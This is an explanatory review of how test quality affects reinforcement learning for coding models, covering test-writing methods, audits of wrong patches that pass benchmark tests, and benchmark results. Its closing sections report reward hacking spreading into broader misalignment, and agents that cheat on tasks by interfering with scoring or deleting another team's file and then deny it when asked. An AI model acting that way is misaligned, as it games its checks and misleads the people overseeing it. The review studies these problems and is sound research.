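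Errors can also be random or systematic. Zhang cites work by Plesner et al. in which models lost little performance when up to 15% of verdicts were wrong. Those errors were random and changed from one pass through the data to the next, so no particular wrong answer kept earning a reward. A weak test accepts the same bug every time. In controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira et al., which Zhang also summarizes, systematic wrong acceptances caused anything from an early plateau to a collapse, and their pattern mattered more than the overall error rate. An error rate like the 5.27% in *X-Coder* is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which programs the errors affect.

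The comparisons between contest datasets fall somewhere in the middle. Their older suites already rejected most wrong programs, so the newer ones had less to correct than the stronger tests in *Arctic-SWE* did. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to separate these explanations, which would keep the tasks and the model fixed, vary the share of weak suites and repeat each run several times.

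## Training models to write better tests

Most of the tests discussed so far came from people or from models not trained specifically to write them. Researchers can also train a model to write tests by rewarding it for each good one. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues published Test Cases Scaling (TCS), in which a single model learns to write both programs and tests.

### Two stages of reward

Each training problem in TCS has a description, a reference solution and a set of tests from the dataset. As a solver, the model writes programs and gets a reward of 1 for each that passes all the dataset tests. As a test writer, it receives the problem and one of its own recent programs, and writes one test, made up of an input and an expected output.

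The tests the model writes never affect the reward for its programs. Their practical use is to help choose the best of several programs after training.

The reward for a test changes partway through training:

- **Stage 1:** A test earns 1 if the reference solution passes it and it isn't copied from the examples in the problem description.
- **Stage 2:** The program shown to the model is now always a wrong one, meaning that it fails at least one dataset test. The new test earns 1 only if the reference solution passes it and the wrong program fails it.

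The first reward alone leads to trivial tests, because the model can do well by choosing inputs with obvious answers. For the delivery function, "an order of 1,000 should give 0" gets the same reward as any other valid test. In the second stage, if the wrong program makes delivery free only above 50, the only whole-number total that can earn the reward is 50.

But the second reward is too rare to learn from at the start, because the model has to find an input that exposes the bug and also work out the correct output. Suppose it finds such an input one time in 20 and works out the correct output one time in five. If these chances are independent, 1% of its tests earn the reward, and about 85% of groups of 16 tests contain no success. The model learns nothing from such a group, because training compares rewards within each group. When Xu and colleagues started with the second reward, their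 smaller model earned almost nothing for a long time, so they switch to it only when about 75% of the model's tests are valid.

In one problem from the study, a program receives some of the scores during a football match and must find the largest possible number of draws. One incorrect program counted some draws twice when the known scores were draws. The model wrote a test with known scores of 0–0, 2–2 and 3–3, on which this program counted 2–2 twice and returned 5 instead of 4.

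### Results on TACO and LiveCodeBench

Xu and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 6,318 TACO problems, then tested them on 1,000 other TACO problems and on LiveCodeBench.

To select a program, the model writes 16 candidates for each TACO problem or 32 for each LiveCodeBench problem, and one test for each candidate. Every candidate runs on all the tests, and the one that passes the most is the final answer. The table shows the share of problems solved with a single program and with this selection. "Imitation" means that the model learned from a fixed set of programs and tests written by a larger model, including tests that exposed wrong programs.

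| Model | Training | TACO, one program | TACO, selected | LiveCodeBench, one program | LiveCodeBench, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 5.6% | 5.8% | 14.4% | 22.0% |
| | Imitation | 9.4% | 15.1% | 17.2% | 24.3% |
| | TCS | 12.3% | 20.5% | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| 7B | None | 14.4% | 18.7% | 28.6% | 43.0% |
| | Imitation | 18.9% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 44.7% |
| | TCS | 24.1% | 35.4% | 37.0% | 48.8% |

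TCS gave the best result in every column. On TACO, it also increased the gain from selection, from 4 points for the untrained 7B model to 11 after training. On LiveCodeBench, the gain from selection fell from 14 points to 12, so much of the higher final score came from better programs.

Many problems come with a few public tests, which can also be used for selection. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained 7B model solved 46.0% of problems using only the public tests, 43.0% using only its own, and 46.2% using both, so its own tests added little to the public ones. After TCS, adding generated tests to a public test raised the TACO score from 36.3% to 39.4%. TACO has no real public tests, so Xu and colleagues used one of each problem's grading tests instead, which probably makes both TACO figures slightly too high.

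To find out which part of the training matters, they also trained the 1.5B model on only one of the two jobs:

| Trained to write | TACO, one program | TACO, selected | LiveCodeBench, one program | LiveCodeBench, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 11.2% | 11.9% | 18.5% | 21.1% |
| Tests only | 7.9% | 15.4% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Both (TCS) | 12.3% | 20.5% | 20.6% | 27.5% |

Learning to write programs did little to improve the model's tests. On TACO, selection added less than one point after training on programs only, but more than seven after training on tests only. Training on both tasks also produced slightly better single programs than training on programs alone, but the difference of one to two points could be due to chance.

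The same model may not need to write both the programs and the tests. When Xu and colleagues used the tests-only model's tests to select among the TCS model's programs, the TACO score was 18.8%, compared with 20.5% when the TCS model used its own tests. Using a separately trained test writer therefore preserved most of the benefit.

When the 7B model was trained with the first reward throughout, without the second stage, it wrote single programs as good as those it wrote after both stages. However, its tests added only 0.9 points to selection with a public test on TACO, compared with 3.1 points after both stages.

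Training a model to write tests doesn't always make it useful, however. Xu and colleagues also tried CodeRM-8B, which learned to write tests by imitating a larger model. Using its tests to select among the 7B model's TACO programs gave 23.7%, slightly worse than the 24.1% for a single program without selection.

### A bound on choosing a wrong program

Xu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that selection picks a wrong program:

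```
chance of a wrong choice <= (N - 1) * exp(-K * (d - a)^2 / 2)
```

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The other symbols are:

- N is the number of candidate programs, at least one of which must be correct.
- K is the total number of generated tests.
- a is the chance that a test's expected output is wrong, as judged by the reference solution.
- d is the chance that a test is valid and makes a particular wrong program fail. The formula uses the wrong program that is hardest to catch.

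The formula comes from comparing one correct program with one wrong program. With probability at least d, a test is valid and catches the wrong program, which puts the correct one ahead by a point. The correct program can lose a point only when a test's expected output is wrong, which happens with probability a. Its lead therefore grows by at least d − a points per test on average.

After K tests, the wrong program could still tie with or beat the correct one by chance. If the tests are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to exp(−K(d − a)²/2). Multiplying this bound by N − 1, the largest possible number of wrong candidates, limits the probability that any of them ties with or beats the correct program.

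The first stage of training aims to reduce a, and the second aims to increase d. The formula requires d to be larger than a, because otherwise misleading tests could outweigh useful ones.

With 16 candidates and a margin d − a of 0.3, the 16 tests used on TACO give a limit of 7.3. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound says nothing here. The table shows how many tests it takes to bring the limit below 5%:

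| Margin, d − a | Tests needed with 16 candidates |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,141 |
| 0.3 | 127 |
| 0.6 | 32 |

The formula gives a worst case, and the measured scores show that selection with 16 tests still helps. Those scores also include problems for which no candidate is correct, so no test could lead to a right choice.

The proof assumes that the tests are independent once the problem and the candidates are fixed. This is reasonable if the model writes each test in a separate call with fresh randomness. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that shared randomness or similar prompts could make the tests dependent, and suggest replacing K with a smaller effective number of tests. In the earlier example of correlated tests, that number could not exceed 20, below the 127 needed here.

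Even independent tests can all miss the same bug. If the model never writes a test with an order of exactly 50, d is zero for the bug "free only above 50", and the formula gives no guarantee however many tests it writes.

For the same reason, an average margin can be misleading. If the margin is 0.6 on half the problems and zero on the rest, the average is 0.3. But 127 tests would be far more than necessary for the first half and would guarantee nothing for the second.

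Writing four tests per candidate instead of one raised the selected scores slightly, by 1.1 to 1.8 points depending on the model and benchmark.

### Opposed rewards in Code-A1

In TCS, the solver's reward comes from the dataset, so a weak generated test can't earn a wrong program a reward during training. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) uses generated tests in the solver's reward, which is riskier.

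Code-A1 argues that one model shouldn't write both a program and its tests if it's rewarded when the program passes. A model that can see its program can raise its reward by writing easy tests. Hiding the program prevents this, but then the model can't aim its tests at particular bugs. Code-A1 therefore trains two models with opposed rewards. The solver, which writes the program, gets a higher reward when the program passes more tests, and the test writer gets a higher reward when the program fails them.

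Each round of training has four steps:

1. The solver writes eight programs for a problem.
2. The test writer reads each program and writes sets of five tests for it.
3. The reference solution runs on every test input. If the expected output is wrong, Code-A1 replaces it with the correct one. It discards duplicate tests and those with inputs that cause an error.
4. The programs run on the remaining tests, and both models receive their rewards.

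The correction in step 3 protects the solver from wrong expected outputs, but the test writer still loses credit for them. Half of its reward is the share of its tests that were valid as written, and the other half depends on how many tests the program fails after correction. For example, if four of its five tests were valid and the program fails two of the five after correction, its reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

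Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. When a problem has such tests, they count for half of the solver's reward, so repeating an old mistake lowers its reward even if it passes the new tests. The test writer then gets a higher reward if its new tests are harder than the old ones.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on 9,688 problems. The table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks. In the "one model" setup, the same model wrote both the programs and the tests, but had no access to the programs when writing the tests.

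| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 60.8% | 68.4% |
| Dataset's own tests | 56.2% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| One model | 55.9% | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Code-A1 | 57.0% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 did best at every size, but by only 0.3 to 1 point over the dataset's tests. Any one of these differences could be chance, though the direction is consistent. The experiment does not show whether one model would learn to write easy tests for itself, because Wang and colleagues ran the single-model version only with the programs hidden.

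Seeing the solver's program seemed to help the test writer. Without it, the 1.5B solver's average fell from 57.0% to 55.0%. In one problem, a program had to find the different sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The solver's program passed the dataset's tests, but it repeated a set when the list contained duplicates. After training, the test writer exposed the bug by trying the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0.

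The contest between the models may matter less than the tests it produces. Wang and colleagues used tests from the trained test writer as a fixed suite to train a new 1.5B solver. The solver averaged 56.8%, almost the same as with tests that changed throughout training. A fixed suite is also easier to check for errors before training.

### Checking programs in HarnessLLM

TCS and Code-A1 both require the test writer to predict the exact output, which limits it to simple inputs whose outputs it can work out. In *HarnessLLM* (November 2025), Liu, Ji and colleagues instead trained models to write a test harness, a program with one part that generates inputs and another that checks the results.

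A harness can test a sorting program without having the correct output in advance, by generating long random lists and checking that each result is in order and contains the original numbers. A harness can also compute the answer by a slow but simple method, or use inputs for which the answer is easy to work out. For a problem that asks for the largest sum of a stretch of different numbers in a list, one harness in the study generated lists of negative numbers, for which the answer is the largest number in the list.

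The model first learns from successful harnesses written by a larger model and then trains by reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 if the reference solution passes the harness and a buggy program fails it. The reward is 0.1 if the inputs are valid and at least one makes the two programs give different results, but the checker's verdict is wrong. Otherwise it is 0. The partial reward has a similar purpose to the first stage of TCS, but it encourages useful inputs rather than correct outputs.

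Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B in the same way, one to write harnesses and the other to write inputs with expected outputs. The table shows how often each produced tests that the reference solution passed and the buggy program failed:

| Buggy programs | Inputs and outputs | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, from a model used in training | 65.1% | 69.9% |
| Codeforces, from a model used in training | 72.2% | 74.4% |
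| LiveCodeBench, from a new, stronger model | 33.3% | 37.2% |
| Codeforces, from a new, stronger model | 32.4% | 37.9% |

The advantage appeared only after reinforcement learning. Before it, harnesses did slightly worse on the first set of bugs and much worse on the second (46.0% against 59.5%), often because the reference solution did not pass them. Writing a reliable checker remained a problem even after training, as 79.1% of the harnesses for the first set contained an input that exposed the bug, but only 69.9% reported it correctly.

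Harnesses work better than input-output pairs when there are many tests. When a model writes more expected outputs, it is more likely to get one wrong and make the suite reject a correct program. A harness can generate more inputs and reuse the same checker. In the experiments, asking the model for more input-output pairs sharply reduced the share of bugs found correctly, while running the harness generators more often maintained or improved it.

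The tests also helped select programs. Qwen3-32B solved 63.5% of 341 LiveCodeBench problems with one program per problem. Using tests to choose the best of eight programs raised this to 67.5% when the tests were input-output pairs, and to 69.5% when they were harnesses.

### Training without reference solutions

TCS, Code-A1 and HarnessLLM all need a reference solution during training. Without one, a program and a test based on the same misreading of the problem can agree, which makes both seem correct.

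*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, a system that avoids this by using trusted tests from the dataset. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. A program counts as correct only if it passes every trusted test, and its reward depends only on those tests.

The correct programs then take the place of a reference solution in judging the generated tests. If they all pass a test, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, it loses a point for each wrong program that passes. Here are the rewards for the earlier group of eight delivery programs, in which two are correct, two are free only above 50 and four always charge 5:

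| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 should give 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 6 | +6 |
| 60 should give 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 6 | +4 |
| 20 should give 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 50 should give 5 | 0 of 2 | 6 of 6 | −6 |

The test that contains the common mistake gets the lowest reward, although most of the programs pass it. This protection depends on how well the trusted tests catch incorrect programs. If they included only orders of 60 and 20, the programs that waive the charge only above 50 would count as correct. Those programs fail the useful test at 50, so its reward would be 0 instead of +6. The method also needs at least one correct program to check the expected outputs against.

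On average, CURE raised the share of valid tests from its 7B and 14B models by 37.8 percentage points and the share of problems solved with one program by 5.3 points. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler reward based only on whether all the correct programs passed the test. With this reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the valid tests, compared with 36.5% under the full reward. This supports the argument in TCS that rewarding validity alone leads to weaker tests.

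Tests from a trained CURE model then served as the only reward for training another model, which improved about as much as it did with the dataset's tests. A model that has learned to write tests from trusted examples may therefore be able to supply rewards for problems that have no tests, though errors in its tests would also affect the training.

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the 14B CURE model wrote mostly valid tests, but they used relatively few different inputs.

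*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen et al., 2025) describes Sol-Ver, a method that uses neither reference solutions nor trusted tests. The model writes several programs and a set of tests, and if at least one program passes every test, Sol-Ver treats that program and the tests as correct. To make false agreement less likely, the model works out each expected output several times and keeps the most common answer. Sol-Ver also chooses tests that cover more branches and have different outputs, so a program can't pass by always returning the same value.

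These precautions catch occasional errors, but they can't correct a misreading that the model makes every time. The results suggest that this problem remained. After three rounds of training, the model's accuracy in predicting outputs on LiveCodeBench rose from 20.1% to 41.5%, but the share of wrong programs that its tests accepted fell only from 20.8% to 18.6%.

CoSPlay tries to detect false agreement without training or trusted tests. It runs 16 programs on 16 generated tests and treats a test as suspicious if only a few programs pass it, because those programs may share an unusual mistake with the test. It replaces the most suspicious test, then uses a test that most programs pass to repair the others. If several programs tie, it runs them on new inputs and favors the largest group that gives the same answers.

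With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of valid tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%, and the share of problems solved after selection rose from 22.1% to 33.2%. But the method depends on correct programs agreeing more often than wrong ones. If 12 of the 16 delivery programs made delivery free only above 50, the correct test at 50 would pass on only four programs, and CoSPlay could replace it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the counts become unreliable when a model is too weak for the problems.

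An unclear description makes a program and its tests more likely to share a mistake, and running more tests may not reveal it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) studies models that revise their programs after seeing test results. In the paper's idealized version of this process, an ambiguous description causes a loss that no amount of test feedback can remove. For example, a model given the shop's misworded notice could write a program and tests that agree with each other but are all wrong about an order of exactly 50.

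## Wrong fixes rewarded in software repair

Coding agents repair software by submitting a patch, a change to a project's code meant to resolve an issue. Developers usually write the tests used to check the patch with one particular fix in mind, so the tests may miss mistakes in a different fix. Liu and colleagues found such gaps in almost a third of the training tasks they checked for *Arctic-SWE*.

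Rajan published an audit of this problem in June 2026 and revised it in November. It covers benchmark tasks and data that agents have already learned from.

### Comparing a patch with the reference fix

To find patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the reference fix, Rajan uses this procedure:

1. A language model searches for patches that pass a task's tests without solving the issue.
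2. The tests run on each patch, and only those that pass go further.
3. A program removes any patch whose changed lines match the reference fix.
4. Claude Opus 5.5 writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 new inputs. It marks the inputs that the issue describes.
5. The script runs on both the reference fix and the patch. If any result differs, the patch counts as a differing patch.

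The script runs twice on the reference fix, so that Rajan can ignore inputs that give a different result each time.

Suppose the shop's code wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50, and a customer reports that only orders below 50 should pay. The reference fix changes `>` to `>=`, and the tests check orders of 60, 20 and 50. Two other patches pass the same tests. One makes delivery free from 49, and the other adds an error message for negative orders. Here is what new inputs would show:

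| New input | Reference fix | Free from 49 | Error for negative orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| −20 | 5 | 5 | error |

Both patches differ from the reference fix, but only the one that makes delivery free from 49 is clearly wrong. The other gives an error message for negative orders, which may be reasonable because the shop's rule doesn't cover them. A difference is therefore worth checking but doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. Differences on inputs that the issue describes are stronger evidence of a mistake, though even these can be harmless, for example when only the order or formatting of the output changes.

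The check can also miss mistakes, because a dozen inputs may not include the one that matters.

### How the rate depends on the search

Rajan applied this check to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the share of tasks where the search found a differing patch that passed the tests. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Model that searched | Differs on any new input | Differs on an input from the issue |
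|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tasks and their tests were the same in every row, so the differences come from the search. Stronger models find more gaps, and so do repeated searches. Across three runs, Sonnet 5.5 found a differing patch for 35 of the 49 tasks. Such a rate means little without the name of the model that searched.

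In the first two rows, the model was given up to 30 lines of the reference fix and told not to copy it. The reference fix itself made up 4% of passing patches with those lines and 31% without them. Rajan suggests that for a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. The model may also have reproduced some fixes from its training data.

An agent in training doesn't see the reference fix, so the 32.0% figure may better reflect its situation. But the agent usually isn't trying to write a wrong patch, and it makes far more attempts than this search did.

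The comparison with the reference fix also corrected the audit's results. Sonnet 4's patches passed the tests on 14 tasks, and the June version reported all 14 (28.6%) as having weak tests. On three of them, every passing patch was the reference fix, apart from a trivial rewording in one case. Excluding those three from the count leaves 11 tasks with weak tests (22.4%).

Rajan used only 49 tasks, the first 50 in the dataset's order minus one whose reference fix did not work in the test setup. All 49 come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Astropy and Django. Even for a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval around 22.4% would run from about 13% to 36%. A person read the patches from Sonnet 4, and counting only those that looked clearly wrong lowers the rate to 16.3%. Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5.

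Weak tests could also make agents look better than they are. Rajan compared the results of 134 agents on the same tasks. On the 28 tasks where Sonnet 5.5's first run produced a differing patch, the agents' success rate was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. However, the gap was almost as large (27.1 points) for the 32 tasks where Sonnet 5.5 had passed the tests with any patch, right or wrong, so most of it seems to reflect how easy the tasks were to pass. All three runs combined gave some evidence that weak tests raise scores further, but the effect was modest.

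Careful maintenance doesn't remove every gap in a benchmark's tests. Engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark, and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 original tasks. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 search 100 of the remaining tasks, and for 23 of them it found a wrong patch that passed the tests. A patch counted as wrong here only if it failed an additional test that the reference fix passed. The same search found such patches for nine of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and for two of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, in which agents work through a command line.

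Researchers can also find weak graders without searching for wrong patches. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan altered the correct outputs in known ways and ran each task's grader on the results, much as mutation testing alters a program and runs its tests. Five graders accepted a clearly wrong output, and none of the searches had found these weaknesses.

### Wrong fixes in training data

The searches measure what the tests allow, which can be very different from what agents submit. Rajan examined 5,016 recorded attempts from SWE-smith, a collection of repair tasks made by inserting bugs into real projects, to see how many wrong fixes had reached a model in training. The open model SWE-agent-LM-32B learned by imitating these attempts. Each attempt was included because its patch had passed the tests, so the tests served as a reward.

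Rajan compared 873 of these patches with their reference fixes, one patch per task, after leaving out those that matched the reference line for line. The patch and the reference behaved differently on at least one input in 530 cases (60.7%), and in 169 (19.4%) they differed on a case that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 patches and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear.

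The same procedure gave similar results for R2E-Gym, a collection that uses real changes from projects' histories. A later check used Open-SWE-Traces, which NVIDIA released in October 2026.

| Training data | Patches compared | Differ on a case from the issue | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | not reported | 2.3% |

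Some of the wrong fixes handled only the values that the tests checked. Others were partial, such as one that loaded 400 of the 589 components it should have. Still others solved the issue but removed an existing security check. In Open-SWE-Traces, seven of the nine wrong fixes were partial or broke something else. The other two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work, so a patch could ignore the issue and still pass.

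Open-SWE-Traces used a stricter review than the other two collections to decide which fixes counted as wrong, so its 2.3% rate does not show that a smaller share of its fixes are wrong. If every disputed case were wrong, the rate would be 4.4%.

The labels are a weakness throughout, because models wrote the new inputs, decided which of them the issue described and judged the differences, and no person labelled any of the training patches. A second model reviewed the same 169 SWE-smith patches without seeing the first model's verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and judged 32 others to be wrong. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must call a fix wrong, and 10.5% if one is enough. The 12 projects in the SWE-smith sample were also not selected at random.

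In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. A model wrote the issue descriptions for SWE-smith, and some did not match the reference fix. An automatic rule that treated every difference from the reference fix as an error would have rejected these 15 patches.

The choice of rule makes an even larger difference for DeepSWE. Rajan checked 1,344 patches from five leading models that had passed DeepSWE's tests. About 40% gave a different result from the reference on a requirement in the instructions, but only 12 patches (0.9%) remained after three model reviews. TestJack, another audit, writes new tests for requirements that a patch may violate and keeps those that the reference passes. According to Rajan, it rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it checked on DeepSWE. The two audits used different models and attempts, so they may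 not have disagreed about the same patches. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the treatment of unclear cases matters more than the sampling error in either figure.

For SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, it is reasonable to infer that at least one in 20 of the rewarded patches that did not copy the reference fix was wrong.

### Repairing the tests

A test catches a wrong patch the same way it kills a mutant, by passing on the reference fix and failing on the patch.

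Rajan first had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 of the SWE-bench tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some tried to load code from the wrong place, and one asserted the opposite of a function's documented behavior. Adding these tests to a training task would have made it reject correct fixes.

A model judge then read the tests and decided whether each would block its target patch. Over four versions of the procedure, the judge credited tests with blocking a patch 92 times. Rajan ran the tests to check, which settled 61 of these verdicts:

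| Result of running the test | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Passed on the reference fix and failed on the target patch | 31 |
| Passed on both, so it blocked nothing | 16 |
| Failed on the reference fix | 14 |

About half of the judge's verdicts were correct. Three of the four versions first discarded tests that failed on the reference fix. This removed one kind of error, but 16 of the 42 verdicts that Rajan could check in those versions still credited tests that blocked no wrong fixes. In the version without this filter, the judge marked seven of eight tasks with weak tests as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

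The other versions' low success rates are partly due to a mistake in Rajan's code, which gave them the wrong target patches. Nineteen of the 20 targets did not match the patches that had originally passed. The June version of the audit had relied on the judge and reported nine of 11 tasks repaired.

The revised repair procedure, which accepts a test only after running it on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, did much better. A second pass through SWE-smith had raised the number of wrong fixes from 60 to 324. The procedure produced a working test for 290 of these (90%) and for all nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces.

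The 61.9% failure rate is for individual tests, whereas the 90% is the share of wrong fixes for which at least one test worked, so the 90% doesn't mean that models now write a good test nine times out of ten. The filter may have been the main reason the outcome changed. Running a test twice takes little effort compared with writing a good one, so a team can tolerate many bad tests if it reliably discards them.

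A test that passes on a reference fix can still reject other correct patches, because it may depend on details of that fix. On DeepSWE, Rajan wrote new tests for the eight tasks with confirmed wrong patches. These tests rejected 31 of the 437 patches that had passed before. Twelve of the 31 were the confirmed wrong patches, but nobody had reviewed the other 19, so some of those could be correct.

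### Judging many correct and wrong patches

To measure both kinds of error, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, collected many patches for each issue. Their benchmark has 619 repair tasks in ten programming languages, with 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 wrong ones from a variety of coding agents. An agent writes a test suite for the issue, and the suite meets the full standard only if it does three things:

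- It fails on the buggy program and passes on the reference fix.
- It accepts every correct patch in the collection.
- It rejects every wrong patch in the collection.

Lu and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and agent software. The best, with GPT-5.6 Sol, met the full standard on 9.21% of the tasks (95% confidence interval 6.95% to 11.47%). These are some of the results:

| Model | Recognized the reference fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Met the full standard |
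|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The differences in the last column between the top three models could be due to chance.

Sol's tests rejected most wrong patches but also about half of the correct ones, so using them as a reward would often penalize an agent for a correct fix. Checking a test on one reference fix is not enough. As the second column shows, Opus 5's suites correctly identified the reference fix on more than two thirds of the tasks, but few of those suites classified all the other patches correctly.

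The full standard is very strict because a suite fails if it misjudges even one patch, and each task has about 133 patches on average. A suite that judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would still fail on about three quarters of the tasks. Lu and colleagues also removed issues that every model in a trial group could reproduce, so the benchmark is harder than ordinary repair work. A suite that fails the full standard can still be useful, so the shares of patches accepted and rejected are probably more informative for training than the 9.21%.

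The labels come from the benchmarks' official tests, which can be wrong, as Rajan's audit shows. Lu and colleagues used a model to screen out tasks with poor official tests and reviewed the results by hand, but some unclear cases remain. One issue was that the web server Caddy could not start if a setting listed more than one network address. Sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses, although the official tests check it. Sol's tests also required an error message if the setting was empty, which the official tests do not. The issue description specifies neither behavior, so Sol's error count on this task partly measures disagreement with the official tests.

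The collection of patches can also help train a model. Lu and colleagues started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on recorded repair attempts. They then added recorded attempts at writing tests to the training data, selecting them either by whether the tests identified the reference fix or by how well the tests evaluated the larger set of patches.

| Training data | Met the full standard | SWE-bench Verified issues solved |
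|---|---|---|
| Repair attempts only | 1.3% | 67.5% |
| With test-writing attempts chosen by the reference fix | 2.3% | 69.5% |
| With the same amount chosen by many patches | 3.2% | 70.2% |
| With twice that amount chosen by many patches | 3.9% | 71.8% |

Learning to write tests seems to have made the model better at repair, but the model trained only on repair attempts also had much less training data in total. Using many patches instead of one reference fix to choose the examples added only 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Lu and colleagues did not test whether this gain was larger than chance would produce.

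### When reward hacking spreads beyond the task

Rewarding wrong fixes might affect more than the quality of a model's code. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, cites a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid et al. at the AI company Anthropic, which found that a model that learns reward hacking in coding tasks can show broader misalignment, meaning behavior in other situations that its developers and users would not want. The coding tasks came from the company's real training environments. Rajan gives this finding as one reason to audit such environments before using them.

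*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication in a simple, openly available training environment, with four or five training runs in each setting. Models that learned reward hacking became more misaligned if the researchers took no precautions. Training in harder-to-exploit environments reduced this effect, which is a reason for using stronger tests. "Inoculation prompting" also reduced it. In this method, the training instructions present the shortcut as acceptable, so that taking it is not disobedience.

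A third precaution failed. The researchers trained models on invented documents meant to give them a belief that would prevent the harm from spreading. The models seemed to hold the belief when the researchers checked their behavior, but reward hacking still made them more misaligned.

These experiments deliberately produced reward hacking, and it is unclear how far their results apply to the wrong fixes in Rajan's audit. A partial fix can be an honest mistake, and rewarding it does not necessarily teach a model to cheat. A patch that handles only the tested values is closer to the behavior in the experiments. Rajan does not count how many of the SWE-smith fixes were of each kind, and the audit did not test whether a few percent of wrong fixes would change a model's wider behavior.

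The newest models do appear to cheat less in use. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test gives agents ordinary tasks and measures how often they cheat to complete them, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes interfering with the scoring and reaching a goal by doing something the agent should not do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a file that another team was using.

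The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon in this table come from the tracker, and the others from Faisal's report:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Opus 5.5 cheated less than the earlier Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Neon less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the two Gemini models may differ in more than age. Not every developer's models have improved, as the figure for Grok 4.7 shows. The estimates are also uncertain because they rest on only 25 scenarios, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

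Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them cheated. Most would not admit to it when asked. The tasks were different from Gray Swan's, so comparing the two tests cannot show a trend.

Neither test measures what models do during training or counts honest mistakes. An agent with a cheating rate of zero could still submit a partial fix and receive full reward from a weak test suite.
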